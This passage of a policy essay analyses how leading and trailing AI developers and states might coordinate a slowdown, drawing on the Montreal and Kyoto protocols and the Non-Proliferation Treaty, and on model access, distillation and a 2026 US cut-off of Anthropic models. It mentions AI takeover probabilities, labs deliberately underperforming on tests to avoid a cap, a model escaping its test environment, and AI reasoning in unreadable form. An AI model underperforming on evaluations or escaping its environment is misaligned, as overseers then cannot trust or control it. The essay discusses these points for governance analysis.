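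Followers can also pool compute, but they usually do it to catch up. The European Union and its member states jointly pay for supercomputers, and researchers and companies apply for time on them. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip is roughly equal to an H100, JUPITER has about 2% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several much larger sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and compared the scheme to CERN. The largest American technology companies, by contrast, will spend about $670 billion this year, mostly on data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

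The *Blueprint* calls for a wider partnership of "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies outside the two superpowers. It argues that together they could build frontier models, and that they need to do so to protect their sovereignty and security. By its figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10% of the world's AI compute, half of it in the EU. China alone has more than all of them combined. But several companies share the American total, so if the partners combined their chips, they might match one leading American lab. They would first have to persuade the private companies that own many of those chips to take part.

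Pooling computing power doesn't slow anyone down, and a successful partnership would add another competitor near the frontier, which usually makes a race more dangerous and an agreement harder to reach. It could still help in negotiations. Forethought suggests that other democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", after the European planemaker that challenged Boeing, unless the United States gave them a share in a joint project. The threat would work only if they had enough compute to carry it out, so even followers that would prefer a joint slowdown have a reason to start catching up first.

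## Setting different limits for leaders and followers

Staggered caps let every competitor keep its own chips and models, whereas under pooling a leader shares its machines. The caps restrict the leader more than the followers, either by being tighter or by starting earlier.

The table applies four designs to the two labs from the earlier example, which start at 100 and 88 points and can each gain 2 points a month.

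| Design | In the example | Where the follower ends |
|---|---|---|
| Later start date for followers | The leader stops now at 100, and the follower stops three months later at 94. | Closer |
| Limit only at the frontier | The leader stops at 100, and the follower continues until it also reaches 100. | Equal |
| Fixed ratio | The follower may have 88% of the leader's level, so it is at 110 when the leader reaches 125. | Still behind |
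| Converging limits | The leader may gain half a point a month and the follower 1.5, so both are at 106 after a year. | Equal |

Starting the follower's limit later is the simplest design, but it requires guessing how fast the follower will improve. A six-month delay would make these two labs equal if that guess were right. If the follower instead gained 3 points a month, it would end up 6 points ahead. If its progress depended heavily on borrowing from the leader, it would slow down once the leader stopped and would still be behind. A limit at a fixed level of capability avoids the guess but requires measuring capability. Ratios make little sense for test scores, so in practice they would apply to compute, as the 1922 naval ratios applied to tonnage.

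### Laws that apply only near the frontier

Some AI laws already treat leaders and followers differently, mainly to spare small companies the paperwork. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

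These laws hardly slow anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that rules like those in SB 53 add about 1% to the cost of training. If that made the leader in the example 1% slower, it would gain 23.76 points in a year instead of 24. But a legislature that wanted a real staggered cap could keep the thresholds and attach stricter limits to them.

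The thresholds identify leaders only roughly. Meta was well behind the leaders on Arena in March, yet its revenue is far above California's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 fell below the European threshold while competing with models above it. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold will also exempt increasingly capable models.

Thresholds could address a common complaint about freezes. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. If the limit were set above the followers' current level, they could keep catching up until they reached it.

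Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could also work as a staggered cap, depending on what triggers it. The proposal, which Lifland quotes, applies to "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities". If that means greater than any existing model's, only the leader has to wait, and a follower that matches the leader's last model can use its own model immediately. If it means greater than the same company's previous model, every frontier lab has to wait, and the time gap between them grows.

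*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. The effect is modest because a lab can continue its research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. But if the leading country had a lead of 4 to 8 months and waited alone, a four-month delay would be a large part of that lead, although followers that borrow from the leader would also slow down somewhat.

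### Designs in the current debate

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three ways to pace AI. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require labs to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits cap how much progress labs can make in a given period. Leicht would use all three in sequence. Each could be staggered but doesn't have to be.

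Input limits usually work like fixed ratios. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that each company uses to improve capabilities, for example at 15%. If an American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, as Parrack estimates, and can use 15% of it for capability research, the Chinese lab would need to use a little over half of its own to keep up. A staggered version could start with those two percentages as caps and bring them together as the Chinese lab acquired more chips.

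Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure, but warns that labs could game them fairly easily. Support for these limits may also depend on a lab's rank. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and Leicht remarks that cynics might point to Meta's weak record on breakthroughs. An equal limit on research would hurt such a company less than a lab whose research keeps it ahead.

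A safety gate applies to the leader first if only the leader has reached it. The leader has to work out how to pass, and a follower that arrives a few months later may be able to copy the method. If it does, it passes faster and more cheaply, which narrows the gap a little further.

The forum post *It might be worth trying to coordinate a slowdown between AI labs* proposes a speed limit that tightens gradually. Each lab would wait a minimum interval between its frontier releases, starting at perhaps two weeks. The interval would grow by two weeks after every release until it reached a ceiling, such as 12 or 24 weeks. The limit would apply only to models above an agreed threshold of capability or compute. The post estimates that labs release models every four to six weeks, so the rule would not affect the first two or three releases.

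Its author expects Chinese labs to be interested because a delay of a week or two is small compared with a gap of three to six months. This argument is not convincing if everyone waits equally, since the follower loses time without gaining ground. It is much stronger if the threshold lies between the leader and the follower, so that only the leader waits. Outsiders can easily check release dates, but a leader could obey the rule while using its unreleased models for research.

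### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for a staggered cap is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrialised countries made about 95% of the world's CFCs, mostly for refrigeration, spray cans and foam. Developing countries wanted refrigerators too, and a freeze would have kept their use of CFCs very low.

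The treaty therefore gave developing countries more time. Its original terms, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 5*, let a developing country delay each cut by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year. It could not exceed that limit during the delay. When its cuts began, it would calculate them from its average use in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower.

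The United States used about 1.3 kg of CFCs per person in 1986, so followers could increase their use but not reach the American level. Because the limit was per person, populous countries could still use a lot in total. China had about 1.1 billion people and could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year, more than the United States did in 1986.

China and India stayed out at first because they wanted money and technology as well as time. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries would pay for the switch to substitutes. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

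The parties also tied the followers' duties to the payments. UNEP's *Article 5*, as amended, makes developing countries' capacity to comply depend on "the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. A country that could not comply for lack of this help could notify the treaty's secretariat, and nobody could start proceedings against it until the parties had met to discuss the case. This reduced the commitment problem, because the leaders could not stop paying and still expect the followers to make their cuts.

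#### What happened to production

Between 1986 and 1990, CFC use rose by 39% in developing countries other than China and India, but India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992) puts the increase at only 2% of the cut in industrialised countries. UNEP later published figures that include China and India, in tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer:

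| CFCs | 1986 | 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, industrialised countries | 1,002,183 | 47,541 | −95% |
| Production, developing countries | 56,068 | 110,080 | +96% |
| Consumption, industrialised countries | 918,173 | 23,748 | −97% |
| Consumption, developing countries | 131,023 | 139,908 | +7% |

Developing countries nearly doubled their CFC production, and their share of the world total rose from 5% to 70%. Most of the increase replaced imports. The gap between what they used and what they made fell from about 75,000 tonnes in 1986 to about 30,000 tonnes in 1997. Similarly, they more than quadrupled their production of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while their consumption rose by only 9%. The grace period shifted production to the followers, but their extra CFC production offset less than 6% of the leaders' cut.

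*Ten years of the Protocol* (India Environment Portal, 1997) reports that the Multilateral Fund had allocated more than $500 million by 1997, and that its projects had eliminated about 20,000 tonnes a year, ahead of target. The reduction was still small compared with the 140,000 tonnes of CFCs developing countries were using.

Developing countries' grace period ended on 1 July 1999, when they began a freeze on CFCs ahead of a complete phase-out in 2010, as India Environment Portal's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* (1999) reported. Industrialised countries had meanwhile brought their own phase-out forward to the end of 1995, the date given in *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* from SARDC, a southern African research centre. The followers therefore had about 14 more years instead of ten. They largely met the 2010 deadline. Scientists later traced new emissions of one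 CFC to eastern China, but these fell sharply after the discovery became public.

The protocol had an advantage that an AI agreement would lack, because CFCs were becoming obsolete. Chemical companies in the leading countries had substitutes to sell, so followers that used their extra years to make more CFCs did not threaten them. An AI lab, however, would use its extra time to get closer to its rival's most powerful technology. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which made staying out costly.

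### The Kyoto Protocol

Ten years later, governments tried a staggered cap on greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level in the period 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits and no date for limits to begin.

In July 1997, before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any treaty that limited American emissions unless developing countries also accepted commitments in the same period. The resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption of China and India.

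The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0 in 1988, so senators did not object to every exemption. That treaty was cheap for the United States, and the exempt countries made only a twentieth of the CFCs. Kyoto's cuts would probably have been expensive. The countries exempt from them already produced more than a third of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and one of them, China, was the second-largest emitter and growing fast.

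A staggered cap on AI would look much more like Kyoto to the Senate. The follower would again be China, this time catching up in a technology that both governments consider important for military power. A fixed end to the exemption would meet one of the Senate's objections to Kyoto, but many senators would still object to letting China catch up at all.

### Spending the lead

A leader may think a staggered cap requires it to give up its lead in exchange for an agreement. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which rules out any design that would let China pass the United States.

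One reply is that a lead is useful partly because it gives the leader time to be careful. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could restrict its own labs for a while and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress or the president may be willing to act without a deal with China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei as similarly arguing that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

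These writers discuss giving up part of the lead. Astral Codex Ten starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If safety rules added 2% to the cost of training, the advantage would still be about 9.8-fold, whereas selling China advanced chips could cut it to about twofold. This is a good answer to the claim that modest safety rules would lose the race, but a much weaker defence of a staggered cap, which would reduce the lead by far more than 2%. Most estimates from 2026 also put the lead below a year.

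Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it started in January 2027. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about that long to catch up if the United States halted, so a cap on American labs alone might use up most of their lead. Larsen and Dean do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but they would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as Plan A.

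Whether that is a good bargain depends on the risk. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, the chance of an AI takeover is 75% in a full-speed race and about 40% if American labs slow down but stay ahead of China. For the leader in the earlier example, where first place is worth 100, a race with a 75% risk is worth 20.5 and an even contest with a 40% risk is worth 42, so the leader should give up its entire lead in exchange for the lower risk. But the 40% figure is for a case in which America stays ahead, and the risk could be higher if China caught up without taking similar care. An official who thinks a race carries only a 5% risk would value it at 77.9 and refuse an even contest with no risk at all, which is worth 70.

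Slowing down can also protect part of a lead by leaving time to improve security. Anthropic used its six-week delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article also presents the shortness of Anthropic's own 14-day wait as a sign of investor pressure to keep pace. A company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to American rivals, so it can safely give up less of its lead than the country can.

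### Baselines

A staggered cap needs an agreed baseline, and each side will prefer one that favors it. The Kyoto Protocol used 1990 as its baseline year, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia's emissions then fell by about a third, so it met its limit without effort and had spare allowances to sell. In an AI agreement, China might want to calculate compute limits from the period before October 2022, when the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports, while the United States would prefer a recent date.

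The data may not exist either. In 1998, less than a year before developing countries were due to freeze their CFC use, UNEP could not calculate baselines for dozens of them, including China and India, because they had not reported their figures for 1995 to 1997. OPEC's members still cannot agree on how much oil each can produce, and chips would be harder to count because they are easier to hide than oil fields.

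Basing limits on future years also rewards countries for increasing consumption before their baselines are set. UNEP compares developing countries' CFC use with 1986 levels but calculates their required cuts from their use in 1995 to 1997, so a country that increased its consumption after signing got a higher baseline. The cap of 0.3 kg per person limited the benefit. A 2016 amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. According to UNEP, it bases the limits for one group of developing countries, including India, partly on their consumption in 2024 to 2026. These countries therefore had eight years' notice before the baseline period began.

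The incentive would be stronger with AI. If compute doubles every six months, a country that persuades the others to count chips a year later would get a baseline four times as high. Setting the cut-off date before the talks began would remove most of this incentive, as it would with a freeze. Negotiators could also copy the Montreal Protocol and use the lower of two figures, such as a country's measured compute and a fixed maximum.

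### When a follower reaches the front

An exemption should end when the follower no longer needs it, but a fixed list of followers can become outdated. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006 and still had no limit under Kyoto. China and South Korea also still count as developing countries under the Montreal Protocol. Governments will resist losing exempt status because it is valuable.

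The agreement could instead apply the limit to whoever is ahead. In the example, the leader would wait at 100 until the follower passed it in month 7, and then the follower would wait while the old leader resumed. The two labs would take turns, so neither would fall permanently behind, and the frontier would advance at about 1 point a month, half its usual speed. But each lab would have a reason to hide its best model or make it do badly on tests, so that it officially ranked second. The inspectors would need access to unreleased models and would have to detect a change of leader within weeks.

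A rule that stops the follower at the leader's level has the same commitment problem as any ceiling, but converging limits make the problem less dangerous. In the example, the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six, which gives inspectors more time to learn what it is doing. The leader also continues its research at a quarter of its usual speed, so it could respond to cheating faster than a lab that had stopped completely.

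## Sharing access to models and research

Shared access lets a follower use models, research or safety tools that it did not build, whereas staggered caps give it time to build what the leader already has. A follower that can use the leader's best model gets most of the same software, medical advice and security fixes as the leader. That makes second place worth more, but the leader is still the only one who can build such a model. The rank order can change once the follower also receives methods or weights (a model's trained parameters) and enough chips to use them, because it can then build such models too.

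In the earlier example with a 15% race risk, the value of second place had to rise from 40 to about 62 before the follower would join a slowdown without payment. If the follower would lose access by racing, a rise to about 47 is enough. But the follower also has to believe that its access will last. Suppose access raises the value of second place from 40 to 55. The follower should then accept if it sees at least a 44% chance of keeping access. If it came to depend on the leader's models, so that losing them would leave it at 30, that chance would have to be at least 66%.

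| What the leader shares | What the follower gains | What the follower can copy | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the leader's servers | The model's work, in the areas the leader allows | Some abilities, by distillation | Yes, within hours |
| Safety tools and test results | Safer models and evidence of danger | The tools; reports of results offer little to distil | Only future ones |
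| Published research | Methods for building its own models | The methods, if it has the chips to use them | Only future work |
| Weights | The model itself | Everything, with unlimited distillation | No |

### Using a model on the leader's servers

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what. Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos models, and by June it had expanded access to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is open only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that limit it in risky areas.

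The two versions score 75.3% and 74.6% on a test of scientific research, so an ordinary customer loses very little outside those areas. But one of those areas is hacking, where a trailing government has most reason to fear a leader. Mythos customers must also, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, and few governments would want a rival country's company to hold a record of their work.

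A lab's best models may not be for sale. The forum post *AI 2040* praises Plan A's goal of limiting the gap between the models a lab's employees use and those it sells. Without such a limit, a follower could have full access to every model on the market and still be months behind the leader's own researchers.

#### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Chinese companies can't officially use Claude. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended its ban to firms anywhere in the world that are more than 50% Chinese-owned, citing distillation as one reason. Anthropic calls itself the only frontier company with such a rule, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

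The ban has been evaded on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A memo from Fudan University (2026) describes American policy on distillation as an effort to keep the competitive order in line with American interests. Anthropic's post partly supports that reading, since it says distillation undermines export controls meant to preserve an American advantage.

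#### How much distillation can copy

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested distillation on a very small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model solved 3% of a set of school mathematics problems after training only on questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions from commercial frontier models. The worked solutions helped much less on a harder set, where the model scored 11% with answers alone and 12% to 16% with worked solutions.

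Developers can therefore protect themselves somewhat by hiding a model's reasoning. Models are also harder to copy on long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that an imitator learns from situations the stronger model encountered, but in use its own mistakes lead it into situations it has never seen. It can come close to the stronger model on a benchmark and still be poor at recovering from errors. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that labs mostly use distilled data to start a model off, and that the large gains come later, from trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

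Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) weighs these limits against some successes. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments), and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, but doesn't make up for having a tenth of the chips. This is more cautious than Gan's estimate that four fifths of a follower's progress comes from the leader, though Gan also counts ideas that spread without distillation.

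If Epoch AI is right, selling China ordinary access would narrow the gap without closing it, and by less than it seems, because Chinese labs already get some access through false accounts. A deal could also make distillation easier to punish. In the economic model of *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), some finite penalty always deters a competitor from distilling, as long as the leader can reliably detect it. Anthropic can do little to punish a company in Shanghai that it already refuses to serve, but a company with legal access could lose that access.

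### The June 2026 cut-off

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company could not separate foreign nationals from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness it had seen was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

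Americans got access back first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June. The order ended on 30 June, 18 days after it began, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Foreign customers had little warning that this was legally possible. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The June order treated remote use as an export and applied equally to allies and China.

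European politicians were already worried about an American "kill switch", and *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the June order as the first time Washington had effectively used one. On 16 July the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent American diplomats a cable with arguments against the phrase. "There is no government 'magic button'", the cable said, in a passage The Jerusalem Post printed from a Reuters report. According to the cable, pausing narrow uses or asking for 30 days of testing before a release is not a kill switch. That is fair for those cases, but the cable did not mention the June order, which had cut off every foreign user of two models at once.

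Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, told Reuters that the Americans had given no sign of being "reliable partners". *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) argues that Washington can't promise allies it will never cut them off, but that it could set clear rules for when it would do so and eventually make those rules law. Such rules would help allies more than China, since the most likely reason for a cut-off would be a security threat from China.

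### Safety tools and test results

Safety tools seem the easiest thing to share, because a leader benefits when its rival's models are safe. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed that companies use a common scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks, and hoped this could become a template for international coordination. A Chinese lab could use such a scale without learning how to build Claude.

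Sharing some tools would give away more. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades to train its own model. A program that judges whether an answer is safe could also help train a model, and with different criteria it could reward skill instead of safety. A detailed report on how a model broke out of its test environment might teach someone to reproduce the escape. Leaders can share conclusions and evidence of danger fairly freely, but they would need to be more careful with automated graders and working attacks.

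The follower keeps any tool it has received. But tools for today's models may not work on the next generation, so the follower still depends on the leader to keep sharing.

### Making frontier research public

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sets out Plan A's requirement that labs publish nearly all their frontier research. Code, training methods and experimental results would be public, while weights, some training data and a few technical settings would stay inside guarded data centres. Anyone could buy time there to run experiments on unfinished models.

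To make theft harder, a research site could be limited to sending out about one megabyte of data a second, with a copy of all of it going into a public record. Stealing a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 12 days at that rate, even if the thief had the whole connection. The limit would give guards time to notice a theft but would not prevent one by itself.

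#### The case for publication

The authors argue that sharing research would reduce racing, because a lab has much less reason to pursue a discovery it can't keep secret. Their example is AI that reasons in a form people can't read. Many researchers think this would make AI less safe, but each company has a reason to work on it in case a competitor does. If every lab could see the others' research, none would need to start as a precaution, and if one did invent something, its rivals would immediately gain the same advantage.

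Publication would also make compliance easier to check. Someone planning an illegal training run can try to guess what a few overstretched inspectors will look for, but can't predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders might run on the public records. *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that it is hard to write good rules for a science that only company employees can see.

Published methods help a follower more than access to a model does because they let it build its own, though they would not necessarily put it in the lead. Epoch AI points out that labs with many chips copy ideas from labs with few, so if both countries published everything, a tenfold gap in compute would stay tenfold. The United States would lose its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in chips, at least until the other parts of Plan A reduced that lead too.

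#### The case against publication

The plan expects the leading companies and much of the US government to dislike the rule because it helps rivals catch up. But its estimates suggest that secrecy would protect less than supporters hope. About 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, and 14% if nobody could leave or send messages out. These are rough guesses, and the plan acknowledges that its writers are not security experts. If they are about right, full publication would leak only 20 percentage points more than a secure site that researchers could leave, and reducing the leak to 14% would require confining them and blocking their messages.

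A more worrying objection is that somebody might publish a method so efficient that it made superhuman AI possible on ordinary hardware. Inspecting data centres would then be useless. A commenter raised this under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A and wanted the opposite rule. Only researchers with security clearance would see advanced work, and American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's labs. Another commenter asked how the deal would survive, since both governments would know the method and either could secretly use it. The first commenter conceded that this would still be very bad, but thought the delay was worth having.

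Plan A's main protection is to restrict the search for new algorithms. That could work if labs obey and if, as one commenter argued, most advances need large experiments. But if a small group could find the dangerous method with few chips, publication would be a serious and irreversible mistake.

Publication might also discourage useful work. The authors worry that companies would avoid tests likely to embarrass them if they had to publish the results.

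### Chinese open models and the organisation in Shanghai

A country that downloads a model's weights can run it for as long as it has the chips, whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. Chinese companies now give away models close to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It also found a somewhat longer lag on extended attacks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

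China has made openness part of its diplomacy. On 16 July, the date of Rubio's cable, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the signatories. The United States, Britain and the EU did not sign. The organisation's tasks include widening access to AI, agreeing technical standards and supporting open-source software, according to RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, Hajdari reports.

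The training places are a small offer for 29 countries, but the open models are valuable, and the June cut-off made them more attractive. Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department adviser, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open models as a result, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

Access to new open models still depends on developers choosing to release them. Epoch AI notes that Meta, once the loudest supporter of open weights, has backed away from them and that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases. Chinese developers also depend on the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, but that American officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips.

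### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The largest attempt to trade access for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

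In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo sees a partial parallel with AI, because the leading power limited itself to get a deal. But he thinks an AI leader has an additional reason to hold back, because its AI might turn on it, whereas a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to.

#### How far each side kept its promise

The countries without nuclear weapons mostly kept their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them. Of the nearly 190 that joined, only North Korea went on to build a bomb, after announcing its withdrawal. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes that failed. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining.

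The countries with nuclear technology only partly kept their promise to share it. They sold reactors and fuel to many members and helped with nuclear medicine and farming. But from the 1970s they became much less willing to sell equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Members who wanted that equipment complained that the treaty gave them a right to it. The suppliers had good reason to be careful. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

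The nuclear powers did worst on disarmament. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and it has around 12,000 now. The reduction came mainly from the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, and none of the five has disarmed. The treaty set no deadline for disarmament. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave the non-nuclear states some power to insist on progress. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely in return for further promises, including the complete test ban, which is still not in force.

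#### The countries that refused

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India objected to the treaty's division of countries into nuclear and non-nuclear states. The cut-off date gave permanent nuclear status to China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, and denied it to India. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

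India had also shown how access can help a follower catch up. The plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The main supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict such sales. In 2008 that group exempted India, giving it most of the access offered under the bargain it had refused. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons or joining the treaty, though it had to open its civilian plants to inspectors.

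Most countries that kept to the treaty were never close to having a bomb, and several that could have built one, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection, so they were quite safe without nuclear weapons. China's position in AI is closer to India's in 1968, because it is capable, close behind, and has no leading country protecting it. The treaty's record suggests that access can keep distant followers out of a race but is much less likely to keep out one that thinks it can catch up.

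### Tarapur

India also depended on a supplier that changed its mind. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide fuel for 30 years for two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and India promised to use only American fuel in them.

After the 1974 test, Congress turned against the arrangement. A 1978 law banned nuclear exports to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states unless they opened all their nuclear plants to inspectors, and after a short grace period it covered existing agreements too. India had accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused to open all its other plants. President Carter approved one more fuel sale in 1980, and the Senate upheld it by two votes. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and China and Russia later did the same.

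Each side thought the other had broken its word. The United States had sold fuel to a country that then exploded a bomb, and India had signed a contract whose terms Congress later changed. A trailing state offered access to American models would have to expect Congress to change its terms too, because no president can bind a later Congress.

India fared fairly well in the dispute because it took years and other countries could make the same fuel. Users of Fable, however, lost access to it in one evening. A buyer without the weights can't store a model's future answers the way it can store uranium.

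### What a trailing state could rely on

Weights that a country already holds are the most dependable form of access, followed by published research. Both become outdated quickly during a race, but they would keep their value during a freeze because nothing better would appear. A leader that wanted to make a freeze attractive could release the weights of its best safe model when the freeze began. The two sides would then have equally good models, though the leader would probably still have more chips. But everyone else would have the model too, and users can strip the safeguards from open weights, so this approach suits only models that are safe without safeguards.

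Access to a model on the leader's servers is the least dependable form of sharing. It could still be useful in medicine or education, where a sudden cut-off would be expensive but not dangerous, and where a follower could keep an open model in reserve. No government should accept it as a substitute for its own abilities in defence. A compromise would be to put a locked copy of the model in a data centre on the follower's territory and have an outside body hold the keys. The leader could then stop sending improvements but could not switch off the existing version. This would require better protection against theft than labs have now.

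A follower gets more assurance when both sides share access. If Chinese and American labs both published their research, either side could stop, but it would then lose access to the other's work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons had nothing similar to withhold once they had extended the treaty.

Open models already weaken deals that offer access to a frontier model in exchange for concessions. A country that can download a model four months behind the frontier will not give up much for that access, particularly after June. The offer is even less attractive to China, because the best open models are Chinese.

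Free access to good open models makes second place more comfortable, which should make followers more willing to accept a freeze. It also makes a freeze harder to enforce, since anyone can start from the latest open release, but it doesn't weaken the case for a slowdown. If only the closed American labs stopped, open models might reach their level in about four months at the recent pace, or somewhat later if open developers had been borrowing heavily from those labs. Any agreement meant to last longer would have to include the Chinese companies that release open models.
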